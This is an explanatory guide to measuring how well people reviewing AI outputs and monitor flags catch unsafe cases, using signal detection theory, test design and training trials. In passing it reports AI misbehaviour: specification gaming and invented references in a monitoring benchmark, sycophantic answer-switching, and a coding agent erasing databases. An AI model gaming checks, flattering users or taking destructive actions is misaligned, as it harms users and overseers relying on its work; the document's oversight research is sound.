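# Measuring misses and false alarms when people review AI outputs and monitoring flags

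## What reviewers of AI outputs decide and the two ways they go wrong

Human review of AI means a person checks what an AI system has produced or is about to do, and can correct or stop it. Hospitals use it for scans read by AI, software firms for code written by AI, and chatbot companies for conversations that look dangerous. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. The reviewer decides whether an AI output, or a case that an automatic check has flagged as suspicious, is safe or unsafe.

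A reviewer can let an unsafe case through, which is a miss, or reject a safe one, which is a false alarm. A reviewer who objects more often will usually catch more unsafe cases but also reject more safe ones, so a reviewer may reduce one error only by increasing the other.

People do not necessarily do this work well. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight and compared them with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that most of that research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight functions the policies assign to them. His examples are government tools, such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding whether to release a defendant. The finding may not apply to other kinds of review, but it does mean that somebody has to measure whether a given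 reviewer catches anything.

### Three review jobs

The most familiar job is checking outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiology department where an AI tool reads head scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives the probability of a bleed. A radiologist looks at the scan and the tool's result, then keeps or overrides the result. Most of the evidence is on the screen, but it isn't always easy to notice. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from recorded consultations, points out that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to notice what is missing.

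Approving an agent's actions is a different kind of work. An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps by itself, using tools such as a command line. If a developer wrongly allows a coding agent to run a command that wipes a live database, there may be no output left to correct. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) cites real losses of this sort, including deleted files and databases erased by an agent of the coding platform Replit. The researchers interviewed 17 experienced developers and found oversight at four points: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The developers wanted efficient oversight more than perfect oversight, and some took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so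 these habits may not be typical.

The remaining job is judging flags. A monitor is an automatic system that reads AI outputs or actions and marks suspicious ones with a flag (or alert). In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged the ChatGPT account of a Canadian teenager who had, over several days, described violent scenarios involving guns. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees read the messages and disagreed. Some saw a possible real-world threat and wanted to inform the authorities, while others doubted that the case met the standard. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reported that the standard was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. OpenAI found no credible or imminent planning, banned the account and did not call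 the police. The following February, police identified the account's owner as the suspect in the killing of eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sorts human roles by their distance from the decision. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The radiologist and the developer who must grant permission are in the loop. OpenAI's employees were on the loop. They read only the conversations that the monitor had flagged, so however skilled they were, they could not catch a dangerous conversation that it did not flag.

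### The four outcomes

Whatever the job, a yes-or-no judgement about a case that is in fact either safe or unsafe can turn out in four ways.

| Outcome | The case is | The reviewer judges it | Head-scan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | unsafe | unsafe | The radiologist overrides a result that overlooks a bleed |
| Miss | unsafe | safe | The radiologist accepts a result that overlooks a bleed |
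| False alarm | safe | unsafe | The radiologist overrides a correct result |
| Correct acceptance | safe | safe | The radiologist accepts a correct result |

Here, "positive" means unsafe, so a positive judgement is an objection. Textbooks usually call the fourth outcome a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present. The name is confusing here because the reviewer has approved a sound output.

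Some papers reverse these labels by treating the good item as the target, such as a genuine photograph among fakes. In those papers, a "hit" means accepting a good item and a "false alarm" means accepting a bad one, which is a miss in the table's terms.

The terms "false positive" and "false negative" often describe the AI's errors, not the reviewer's. Gaube and colleagues use "false positives" for scans on which the tool reports a bleed that is not there. A radiologist who accepts such a result has made a miss. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a set of experiments on a simulated medical task, also uses both terms for the AI's mistakes. Similarly, when a monitor flags a harmless conversation and a reviewer clears it, the monitor has raised a false alarm, but the reviewer has made a correct acceptance.

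The labels have meaning only once the question being judged is fixed. OpenAI's employees had to decide at least two questions, whether the account broke the usage policy and whether the case warranted a call to the police. They judged that the account did break the policy, and the company banned it. They also judged that the case did not warrant a call to the police, and in hindsight that looks like a miss. But the company's standard was based on imminent planning, and the later attack does not prove that the messages contained any. The public also knows about this case because of the attack, and nobody outside the company can say how many similar accounts belonged to people who harmed no one, so one case, however terrible, cannot settle whether the threshold was wrong.

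### Who pays for each error

A miss mostly harms people who took no part in the review, such as the patient whose bleed goes untreated or the customers whose records disappear. Reviewers can also be blamed. Green argues that oversight policies let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto front-line staff, and Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for failures that designers or organisations caused.

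The harm from false alarms is spread more thinly, so it is easier to overlook. Sometimes it is lost work, as when a developer blocks a harmless command and the agent's task stalls. It can also be a wrongful sanction, such as a ban on an innocent user or a visit from the police. OpenAI said it was cautious about referrals because it has to weigh possible violence against users' privacy and the distress that police contact could cause without strong evidence. In medicine, a false alarm can do as much damage as a miss. A radiologist who overrides a correct "no bleed" finding exposes the patient to unnecessary treatment, while overriding a correct "bleed" finding withholds treatment the patient needs.

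Review also takes attention, whether or not it finds anything. *For the record* summarises simulations in which clinicians took a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which comes to an hour and a half a day for twenty patients. That time can be useful, since human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Time spent on false flags is much less useful, and reviewers who see too many may stop responding properly, a problem known as alert fatigue.

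The relative harm of misses and false alarms depends on the job. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* describes a tool that checks pills for dispensing errors, where a false alarm may cause a minor disruption but a miss could mean that a patient gets the wrong drug. In that job, it makes sense to object even on weak evidence. Deciding whether to refer a case to the police is harder, because either error can seriously harm someone.

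### Telling cases apart and being ready to object

Signal detection theory describes decisions that people make on imperfect evidence. It developed in the psychology of perception and is now also used in medicine to judge diagnostic tests. Applied to review, it assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of danger, weak or strong. Unsafe cases give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap, so some safe outputs look alarming and some unsafe ones look ordinary.

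The reviewer therefore has to set a threshold for how bad a case must look before they object to it. Lowering the threshold catches more unsafe cases but also more safe ones that happen to look bad, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold can never reduce both errors together. To reduce both, the reviewer needs better information or has to learn to read it better, so that safe and unsafe cases overlap less in how bad they look.

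Discrimination, written d′, measures how well a reviewer separates unsafe cases from safe ones, regardless of how readily they object. The criterion, written c, measures how unsafe a case must seem before the reviewer objects, so a reviewer with a low criterion objects readily.

Two reviewers can be about equally good at telling safe cases from unsafe ones and still get very different results. Suppose that on a test with as many safe cases as unsafe ones, Ana catches 84% of the unsafe cases and wrongly objects to 16% of the safe ones, while Ben catches 98% and wrongly objects to 50%. Ben seems better if we count only the unsafe cases he catches, but he also blocks far more safe ones. Under the standard version of the theory, which assumes that impressions of safe and unsafe cases follow bell curves of equal width, their discrimination is almost identical, and Ben simply objects on weaker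 evidence. Training Ana to spot more danger signs would therefore be an odd way to close the gap between their hit rates. Telling her to object sooner might close it, but she would then raise about as many false alarms as Ben.

### What overall accuracy hides

The most obvious score for a reviewer, the share of cases they get right, can make reviewers of similar ability look different. On the test above, Ana scores 84% and Ben 74%, although their abilities are almost equal under the theory.

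The problem gets far worse when unsafe cases are rare, as they usually are in ordinary work. If 100 of 10,000 outputs (1%) are unsafe, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 9,900 times and has an accuracy of 99%, but catches no unsafe outputs. A conscientious reviewer who catches 90 of the unsafe outputs and wrongly objects to 495 of the safe ones (5%) is right 9,495 times. That is an accuracy of about 95%, which ranks the conscientious reviewer below the one who read nothing.

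Even diligent reviewers can stop checking a system that has long been reliable. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* begins with a heart-screening system that works reliably for months, then malfunctions and starts to miss murmurs. A clinician who had stopped checking its outputs during those months would still have had an excellent accuracy record when the malfunction began.

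Counting only the catches is misleading, because a reviewer who objects to every case has a perfect hit rate. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that common measures in research on the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance during long periods of watching, obscure response bias, which is the observer's general leaning towards one answer. Separating discrimination (how well a reviewer tells unsafe cases from safe ones) from the criterion (how readily the reviewer judges a case unsafe) requires both the share of unsafe cases judged unsafe and the share of safe cases judged unsafe.

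### Oversight as signal detection, and what comes after detection

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed treating human oversight of AI in these terms. They argue that detecting errors reliably is crucial to oversight that reduces risk, so one should ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect "sensitivity" (how well people distinguish errors from correct outputs) and "response bias" (how readily they report an error, given the evidence they perceive).

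Two well-known reactions to AI show why the separation is useful. Laux (2024), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, contrasts automation bias, where people overestimate an AI's accuracy, with algorithm aversion, where they prefer human predictions even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. In signal detection terms, algorithm aversion looks like a low bar for objecting and automation bias like a high one. This mapping is only approximate, because someone who accepts the AI's answer without looking at the evidence has also stopped discriminating between correct and incorrect outputs.

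More boldly, Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors as well as inaccurate ones, and they accept that detecting unfairness requires a choice of standard. In their example, retold in Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an AI system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which may breach the minimum set by the system's provider. Yet inviting one more woman would remove the gap, and the reviewer or their supervisor may have discretion to decide that the result is fair. Whether an objection counts as a hit or a false alarm therefore depends on whose standard applies, and the theory does not settle that.

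The 2024 paper is a conceptual argument and does not show that measuring reviewers this way improves oversight. The approach is at least workable in experiments. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online studies that used signal detection theory to examine how well people validated information extracted by an AI system.

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube and colleagues, including Langer and Baum, builds on the proposal. It still treats monitoring as signal detection, but as part of a longer process in which the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes. In the radiology example, the radiologist notices a wrong result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report. On a slower cycle, a clinical safety officer watches for patterns across many scans, and a clinical lead can suspend the tool for the conditions it handles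 badly.

In this framework, monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the overseer notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer who misses an unsafe case because the log never showed it has a different problem from one who read the log and dismissed what it showed, but a count of misses treats them the same. Gaube and colleagues list how serious the overseer believes errors would be among the factors that shape interpretation, so interpretation affects the criterion as well as discrimination.

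Intervention has two further preconditions, based on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024). The overseer must be able to act, which takes authority and willingness as well as skill, and the situation must allow a workable action. A developer who spots a destructive command after the agent has run it has judged correctly, but too late to help.

There is little evidence for the framework so far. It has been turned into a template and filled in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The hiring example revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. Finding this risk on paper is useful, but it is not a measured reduction in harm, which is the framework's own test of effectiveness.

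The Tumbler Ridge case suggests why it is right to look beyond detection. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies the claims. If they are true, some reviewers judged the case correctly but lacked the authority to act on it, and more training in spotting dangerous conversations would not have changed the outcome.

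## Building a test for reviewers

A reviewer test is a set of safe and unsafe cases with known answers, which people judge as they would at work. It measures only how well they judge, so a separate check is needed to find out whether they would have the time and authority to act on a correct judgement.

### Writing the rule for "unsafe"

Counting misses requires a written rule for what is unsafe, and the rule should cover only one question. A test that mixed the two questions from the Tumbler Ridge case, about the usage policy and about calling the police, would give error rates that nobody could interpret. The rule should also rely only on what a reviewer could have known when deciding. If a case is labeled "unsafe" because of something that happened months later, the scores will partly reflect luck.

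The rule also has to specify whether intent matters. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a large set of cases for testing monitors that are themselves language models. One kind of misbehaviour it covers is specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in how its work is checked. A response counts only if the model pursued the appearance of success while violating the intended task, so code that fails because the model wasn't good enough doesn't count. That makes sense for a test about cheating, but a team that reviews code before release wants to stop broken programs either way, so its rule should cover both gaming and honest failure.

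A few borderline examples, each with its answer and the reason for it, will make the rule much easier to apply. Grading each unsafe case by severity also helps, because a plain miss rate counts an erased database the same as a mildly misleading sentence.

### Collecting unsafe cases

The unsafe cases should be of several kinds, because a reviewer can be good at catching one kind and poor at another, as automatic monitors are. When Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open language model, on their cases, it missed 59% of the insecure code but only 17% of the harmful answers to questions, a difference that an average would hide.

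A test built only from the monitor's flags, the easiest source of unsafe cases, omits the unsafe outputs that the monitor missed. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are unsafe, and the monitor flags 60 of them along with 300 safe ones. Reviewers who catch 54 of the 60 have a hit rate of 90% on flagged cases. Yet the monitor and reviewers together catch only 54 of the 100, because 40 unsafe outputs never reach a reviewer. The flagged cases may also be more blatant than the missed ones, since the monitor flags only what it can detect.

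If reviewers only judge flags, flagged cases are a fair test of their work. To find out what the monitor missed, experts have to read a random sample of unflagged outputs, which is slow. In the example, only 40 of the 9,640 unflagged outputs are unsafe, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about four unsafe outputs.

Working backwards from harm can be a quicker way to find test examples. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists on 50 mammograms that showed cancer. Some had been taken a year or two before the cancer was detected, and a radiologist had passed them as clear although the lesion was visible in hindsight. After an incident, an AI team could similarly look for earlier unflagged outputs that pointed to it. If there aren't enough real examples, the team can write some.

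### Choosing safe cases that look unsafe

The measured false-alarm rate depends on which safe cases the test includes, and easy ones make it look too low. Suppose a person who approves a coding agent's commands wrongly blocks 1% of the commands that only list files and 30% of the harmless commands that delete temporary files. Their measured false-alarm rate would be 1% if all the safe cases were file listings and 30% if they were all deletions. The easier test would also exaggerate how well the reviewer separates safe commands from unsafe ones.

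Look-alikes, which are safe cases that resemble unsafe ones, matter most when testing people who judge flags, because the safe cases in their queue are the ones the monitor wrongly flagged. For reviewers who see every output, a test whose safe cases are all look-alikes would overstate how often they raise false alarms. A test can include both look-alikes and ordinary safe cases if the results are reported separately for each.

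The design of AutoMonitor-Bench is worth borrowing. It has 3,010 cases, with each of the 1,505 unsafe ones paired with a benign one. In one pair, two answers complete the same piece of web code. One turns a visitor's input into plain text before displaying it, while the other skips that step, so a visitor could plant a malicious script in the page. The answers look much alike, so a monitor has to detect the missing step and can't do well by flagging every mention of web code.

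The pairs fall into three groups:

| Group | Cases | Example of an unsafe case |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | Code with a security hole |
| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | A model drops a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one |
| Specification gaming | 876 | A model invents references because nobody will check them |

Yang and colleagues order the groups by how well hidden the misbehaviour is, not by how much harm it does, so a team that uses the scheme still needs its own severity grades.

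When the reviewers are people, the design should change so that each reviewer sees only one half of any pair, with some seeing the unsafe half and others the safe half. Someone who sees both can compare them to work out which is worse, which is rarely possible in real work. Both halves should also come from the same source. If all the unsafe cases came from a security team's files and all the safe ones from ordinary logs, reviewers could learn to tell them apart by their formatting.

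### Settling the correct answers

The correct answers must come from a source other than the reviewers being tested. If a team's own judgements are used as the answers, anything the whole team overlooks will be recorded as safe, and the test will never count it as a miss. Using the monitor's verdicts is no better, because a reviewer who always agreed with the monitor would get a perfect score.

Medicine offers a good model for establishing the correct answers independently of the reviewers' opinions. In their study of radiologists, Evans and colleagues used biopsies to confirm the cancers and counted a mammogram as normal only if the woman showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

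A test builder can do this kind of check on some AI outputs by running the code in a sealed-off environment, looking up a cited source or working through the arithmetic. Yang and colleagues did something similar for sycophancy, using questions with established answers, many of them mathematical. They recorded a model's answer to each question with and without a misleading hint, such as a user's claim to be certain of a wrong answer. They kept a case only if the model was right without the hint and switched to the wrong answer with it. In these cases, the answer is known to be wrong and the hint probably caused the error.

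Other parts of the benchmark have a weaker basis. For harmful requests, Yang and colleagues relied on older ratings of which of two responses people preferred, but the preferred response may still be bad.

Where no outside check exists, experts have to decide. They should work separately, without seeing the monitor's score, and with more time and information than the reviewers will get. For specification gaming, Yang and colleagues had two people review each response and labelled it as gaming only if both agreed. In the main text the pair are called domain experts, but in the appendix they are described as two PhD students trained in psychology and data science. The cases include digital forensics and dilemmas for junior doctors, so the pair may sometimes have agreed on a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues say the lack of fully verifiable answers is a central difficulty in evaluating monitors.

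Experts will also disagree, as OpenAI's employees did over the Tumbler Ridge account. The rule may be unclear. If one expert counts a vague threat as unsafe and another doesn't, the test builder should clarify the rule and ask both to judge again. An expert may also have missed a detail, which the experts can resolve by discussing the case after recording their separate answers.

Experts will still disagree on some cases. Dropping these cases makes the test cleaner but easier, because they are often the hard ones, and the resulting error rates apply only to clear-cut cases. Keeping them and scoring reviewers against the majority verdict seems harsh when the experts are closely split. If three experts say unsafe and two say safe, a reviewer who says safe is marked wrong despite agreeing with two of the five.

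It is better to calculate error rates from the agreed cases and separately report the share of disputed cases that each reviewer objects to. If reviewers can pass a case to a senior colleague in the real job, they should be able to do so in the test, and that may well be the right response to a disputed case.

### Rare cases are easier to miss

Prevalence, the share of cases under review that are truly unsafe, also affects the result, even when the individual cases stay the same. People usually miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which is called the prevalence effect.

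Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among other objects in displays of overlapping, see-through photographs. When half the displays contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, and they were also much quicker to answer that no tool was there. Twelve observers each went through 2,000 displays at the 1% level, so only about 20 of each person's displays contained a tool.

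Some of these misses seem to come from hasty keypresses. In later experiments, people caught such mistakes when they could correct their last answer. A test should therefore let reviewers take back an answer if they can do so in their real work.

Other researchers have since found the effect in many kinds of search. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) lists examples involving road hazards, baggage scans, skin lesions and mammograms. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

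The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues is the closest to real review work. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. Nine months later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in one laboratory session, where half the scans showed cancer.

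| | Live work, about 1% with cancer | Laboratory, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal scans wrongly reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in live work were found by all six radiologists in the laboratory. But prevalence was not the only difference between the two settings, because the radiologists in the laboratory also knew that they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in live work. That is plausible, but people may also look harder when they know they are being tested.

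The usual explanation of the effect is that people raise their criterion for things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the typical pattern as a fall in both hits and false alarms. But the review also reports that people look at fewer objects when targets are rare, so some targets go unexamined.

A change of criterion alone does not seem to explain the mammogram figures. Under the standard version of signal detection theory, a change that raised misses from 12% to 30% should have cut false alarms from 27% to about 10%, but they fell only to 20%. This is a rough calculation from pooled figures, but it suggests that the radiologists also separated the two groups less well in live work.

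Wandering attention could produce such a loss. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed a larger share of the targets when they were rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. The evidence relies on self-reported attention, but if the finding is correct, telling reviewers to be more suspicious would address only part of the problem.

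Feedback may also affect which error becomes more common when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% or 20% of the displays held a target. People who got feedback after each trial missed more targets when targets were rarer. Without feedback, people did not miss reliably more, but they raised more false alarms. Cox suggests that people without feedback suspect they are missing targets and start to report targets more readily.

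This is a conference abstract, and a target that appears in one of every five displays isn't rare. Dewis and colleagues also gave no feedback and still found more misses, so feedback can't be the whole explanation. The safest course for a test builder is to copy the conditions of the job. If reviewers rarely learn at work whether they were right, the test shouldn't tell them after every case.

Rarity can also matter for each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 types of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise, and the comparison doesn't separate rarity from difficulty. Still, a reviewer who reliably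 catches common policy violations could do badly on a kind that comes up twice a year, so each rare kind needs enough test cases to be scored separately.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people looking at pictures. Reading a long transcript or a log of an agent's actions is different work, so the effect could be larger or smaller there. An email study gives some reason to expect the effect with text as well. In a simulated office job where people handled 300 emails, attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

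### A balanced test or a realistic mix

A test builder has to choose between a balanced test, with about as many unsafe cases as safe ones, and a realistic one, in which unsafe cases are as rare as they are in reviewers' actual work.

The balanced test measures more precisely for the same effort. With 100 unsafe cases among 200, each miss moves the miss rate by one percentage point. At 1% prevalence, 200 cases contain two unsafe ones, so the miss rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To include 100 unsafe cases at that prevalence, the test would need 10,000 cases, and at two minutes each that is more than 300 hours of reading for every reviewer. (How many cases a test needs for a given margin of error is a matter for the calculations.)

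The drawback is that the error rates may not carry over to live work. In the mammogram study, readers missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory and 30% in the clinic. Discrimination may carry over better than the miss rate. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory research by Gur and colleagues in which prevalence did not change a measure of discrimination, although their own figures leave some doubt that this holds in the clinic.

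A balanced test suits comparisons, such as one reviewer against another, one kind of unsafe case against another, or the same people before and after training. Everyone faces the same mix, so a bias from the mix matters less. A realistic mix is right for estimating how many unsafe cases will get past reviewers in live work. A team should also use one to check that an improvement found in a balanced test holds when unsafe cases are rare, before relying on that improvement.

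A mix with 10% unsafe cases is a workable compromise when a fully realistic mix isn't practical. It needs 1,000 cases to include 100 unsafe ones, and 10% was rare enough to produce the effect in the experiment by Dewis and colleagues.

Even a test with a realistic mix of cases may not recreate working conditions in an afternoon. CREST's *detecting rare targets* notes that people slowly build up an expectation of how often targets appear, and that long experience influences them more than the last few trials do. Newcomers won't have learned to expect few targets by the time a short test ends, and experienced reviewers may set that expectation aside once they know they are being tested. The radiologists still caught 88% of the cancers in the laboratory after years of screening in which about three scans in a thousand showed cancer. The most realistic test is the one Evans and colleagues ran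 first, in which they placed known cases unannounced in ordinary work. A team that does this routinely can check its reviewers over time.

### Testing whether training works

Reviewers often score higher when they are retested after training, but the rise alone doesn't show that the training worked, because they may have got used to the test. If the team trained only its weakest scorers, some of them had probably just had a bad day on the first test and would have improved anyway. In one trial of lie-detection training with about 150 older adults, the untrained group improved between the two tests, while those who learned to read facial cues got worse.

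A trial of reviewer training needs an untrained group, and reviewers have to be assigned to the two groups at random. If they can volunteer for training, the keener ones may end up in the trained group, and they would have improved more than the others even without training. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways nobody has thought to measure. Both groups take the same tests at the same times.

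The second test needs new cases, or it will partly measure memory. No two sets of cases are exactly equally difficult, so half of each group should take set A first and set B second, and the other half should take them in the reverse order. If the cases come in pairs, a reviewer who has seen one case in a pair shouldn't get the other in a later test. Another test some weeks later, again with new cases, shows whether the improvement lasts. People often do well straight after a lesson, so a team that tests only then can't tell whether reviewers have learned the material or are just benefiting from a recent reminder.

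Some of the later cases should be of a kind that the reviewers' training left out. When Yang and colleagues trained the small Qwen monitor on examples of insecure code, its miss rate on new cases of insecure code fell from 59% to zero, with few false alarms. But its miss rate on specification gaming in code, which it had not seen in training, rose from 49% to 86%. Testing it only on insecure code would have made the training look like a complete success. People may generalise better than a small language model, but the only way to know is to include unfamiliar cases.

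Another of their trained monitors shows why the trial has to measure both misses and false alarms. After training on sycophantic answers to questions, it flagged most cases, whether or not they were benign. It missed at most 21% of the problem cases in any category, but it wrongly flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign ones.

People may do the same, and comparing them with an untrained control group won't show why. Besides teaching its content, training takes people away from their usual work, suggests that unsafe cases are common and important, and lets them know that somebody will be checking. Any of this could make them read more carefully or object more readily, even if the cues they learned were worthless. Sham training controls for this by giving the control group a session of the same length and style, but with content that has no real value for the task.

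The idea has a history in lie detection research. Nonverbal signs of lying, such as fidgeting, are weak and inconsistent, yet people taught to look for them did slightly to moderately better than people with no training. In 2005 the communication researcher Timothy Levine and four colleagues tested whether training itself might explain the improvement, by making people listen more critically whatever they were taught. Their three experiments compared real training with bogus training and with no training.

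In the first experiment, the group with bogus training was the most accurate. The second experiment did not reproduce that result. The researchers then recorded which behaviours differed between the liars and the truth-tellers on their tapes, and based the real training in the last experiment on those. They concluded that training effects were small and varied greatly between messages. Valid training was not much better than bogus training, they found, and bogus training could still produce a significant improvement over none. Levine later described the benefit of bogus training as equal to the average gain from nonverbal training in earlier research.

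That summary is firmer than the experiments justify, given the failed replication. Lies are also especially hard to teach people to detect because they have few reliable cues, whereas insecure code has a definite flaw that a lesson can cover. Real training may therefore beat sham training more clearly for some AI outputs. But the work does show that if researchers compare trained people only with untrained people, they can credit a lesson's content with an improvement that came from simply having a lesson.

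The most informative trial has three groups. The figures below are invented to show how to read one.

| Group | Unsafe cases caught, before and after | Safe cases rejected, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Real training | 60%, then 76% | 20%, then 22% |
| Sham training | 60%, then 70% | 20%, then 28% |
| No training | 60%, then 63% | 20%, then 20% |

The trained reviewers gained 13 points more in hits than the untrained ones, but only 6 points more than the sham group. False alarms rose by 8 points in the sham group, about what we would expect if those reviewers had become more willing to object but no better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones. The trained group caught more unsafe cases with hardly any extra false alarms, so its training did improve discrimination. Looking at hits alone would have suggested that most of the training's benefit was a placebo effect.

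Sham training must be credible and harmless. For people who review AI-written code, it could teach them to look at comment length, provided the test builder has checked that comment length is unrelated to safety in the test cases. If the sham cues misled reviewers, the control group would get worse and the real training would look more effective than it is. If the real training proves useful, control-group reviewers who do live work should get it as soon as the last test is over.

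## Calculating and reading the two error rates

The test gives each reviewer a hit rate, H, which is the share of unsafe cases they called unsafe, and a false-alarm rate, F, which is the share of safe cases they called unsafe.

A hypothetical reviewer judges 100 unsafe and 100 safe cases. Before training, she objects to 60 of the unsafe cases and 10 of the safe ones. Her team can send her on Course A or Course B. On a fresh test of the same size, she would object to 80 unsafe and 25 safe cases after Course A, or 80 unsafe and 10 safe cases after Course B. Both courses halve her misses, from 40 to 20, so a team that counted only misses would choose the cheaper course.

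### Calculating d′ and c

Both measures use a function called z, which converts a share p into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area under the curve to its left. Half the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(0.5) is 0. The standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely values spread around their average. About 84% of the area lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Excel calculates z with NORM.S.INV, and the statistics language R with qnorm.

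d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, d′, is how much worse the average unsafe case looks to the reviewer than the average safe case, in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, she can't tell unsafe cases from safe ones. The criterion, c, is how far her threshold for objecting is from the midpoint between those two averages. A positive c means she wants stronger evidence before she objects, and a negative c means she objects readily.

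Before training, z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.10) is −1.28. That makes d′ 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53, and c about 0.51.

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| After Course A | 80% | 25% | 1.52 | −0.08 |
| After Course B | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Course A made her readier to object without changing how well she could tell unsafe cases from safe ones, which only Course B improved. Telling her to object sooner could have had the same effect as Course A, because a reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 who lowers her threshold until she catches 80% of the unsafe cases will wrongly reject about 24% of the safe ones.

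Her c also fell after Course B, although she still rejects 10% of safe cases, so her threshold has not moved relative to them. Unsafe cases now look worse to her, which moves the halfway point closer to her threshold. A change in c is therefore easy to misread without the false-alarm rate.

Published values of c also need care, because some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses both conventions. People who readily say "yes" have a negative c in its text and a positive c in its tables.

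A high criterion can cause misses even when the person has detected something. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) flashed an unexpected red line while people were comparing the arms of a cross, and 28.6% of them said they had noticed nothing unusual. When asked which side the line had been on, 63.6% of those people chose correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers measured false alarms in a later experiment by showing some people no extra object. The hit rate was 71% and the false alarm rate was about 7%, which gives a criterion (c) of 0.45, so the group tended to say "no" when unsure. A reviewer who passes an unsafe case may likewise have had a suspicion that seemed too weak to report.

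The right remedy for misses depends on their cause. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, say this is usually because the inspectors' criterion for calling an item faulty changes. Remedies aimed at the criterion would fail if the inspectors were instead becoming less able to see the faults.

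### Rates of 0% and 100%

The function z has no finite value at 0 or 1, so the formula gives no usable d′ for a reviewer who catches all 100 unsafe cases. The log-linear correction avoids this by adding half a case to the hits and to the false alarms, and one case to the totals of unsafe and safe cases. A score of 100 out of 100 becomes 100.5 out of 101, or 99.5%. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, advocates of the correction apply it to every reviewer, whether or not the rates are extreme. A more common method changes only the extreme rates, but it gives biased results and may work less well.

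Correcting a perfect score cannot replace information the test failed to collect. The corrected score is 97.6% on a test with 20 unsafe cases and 99.5% on one with 100. With the same false-alarm rate, this difference in test length alone would change d′ by about 0.6, as much as the gain from Course B. If many reviewers score 100%, the team needs a harder or longer test.

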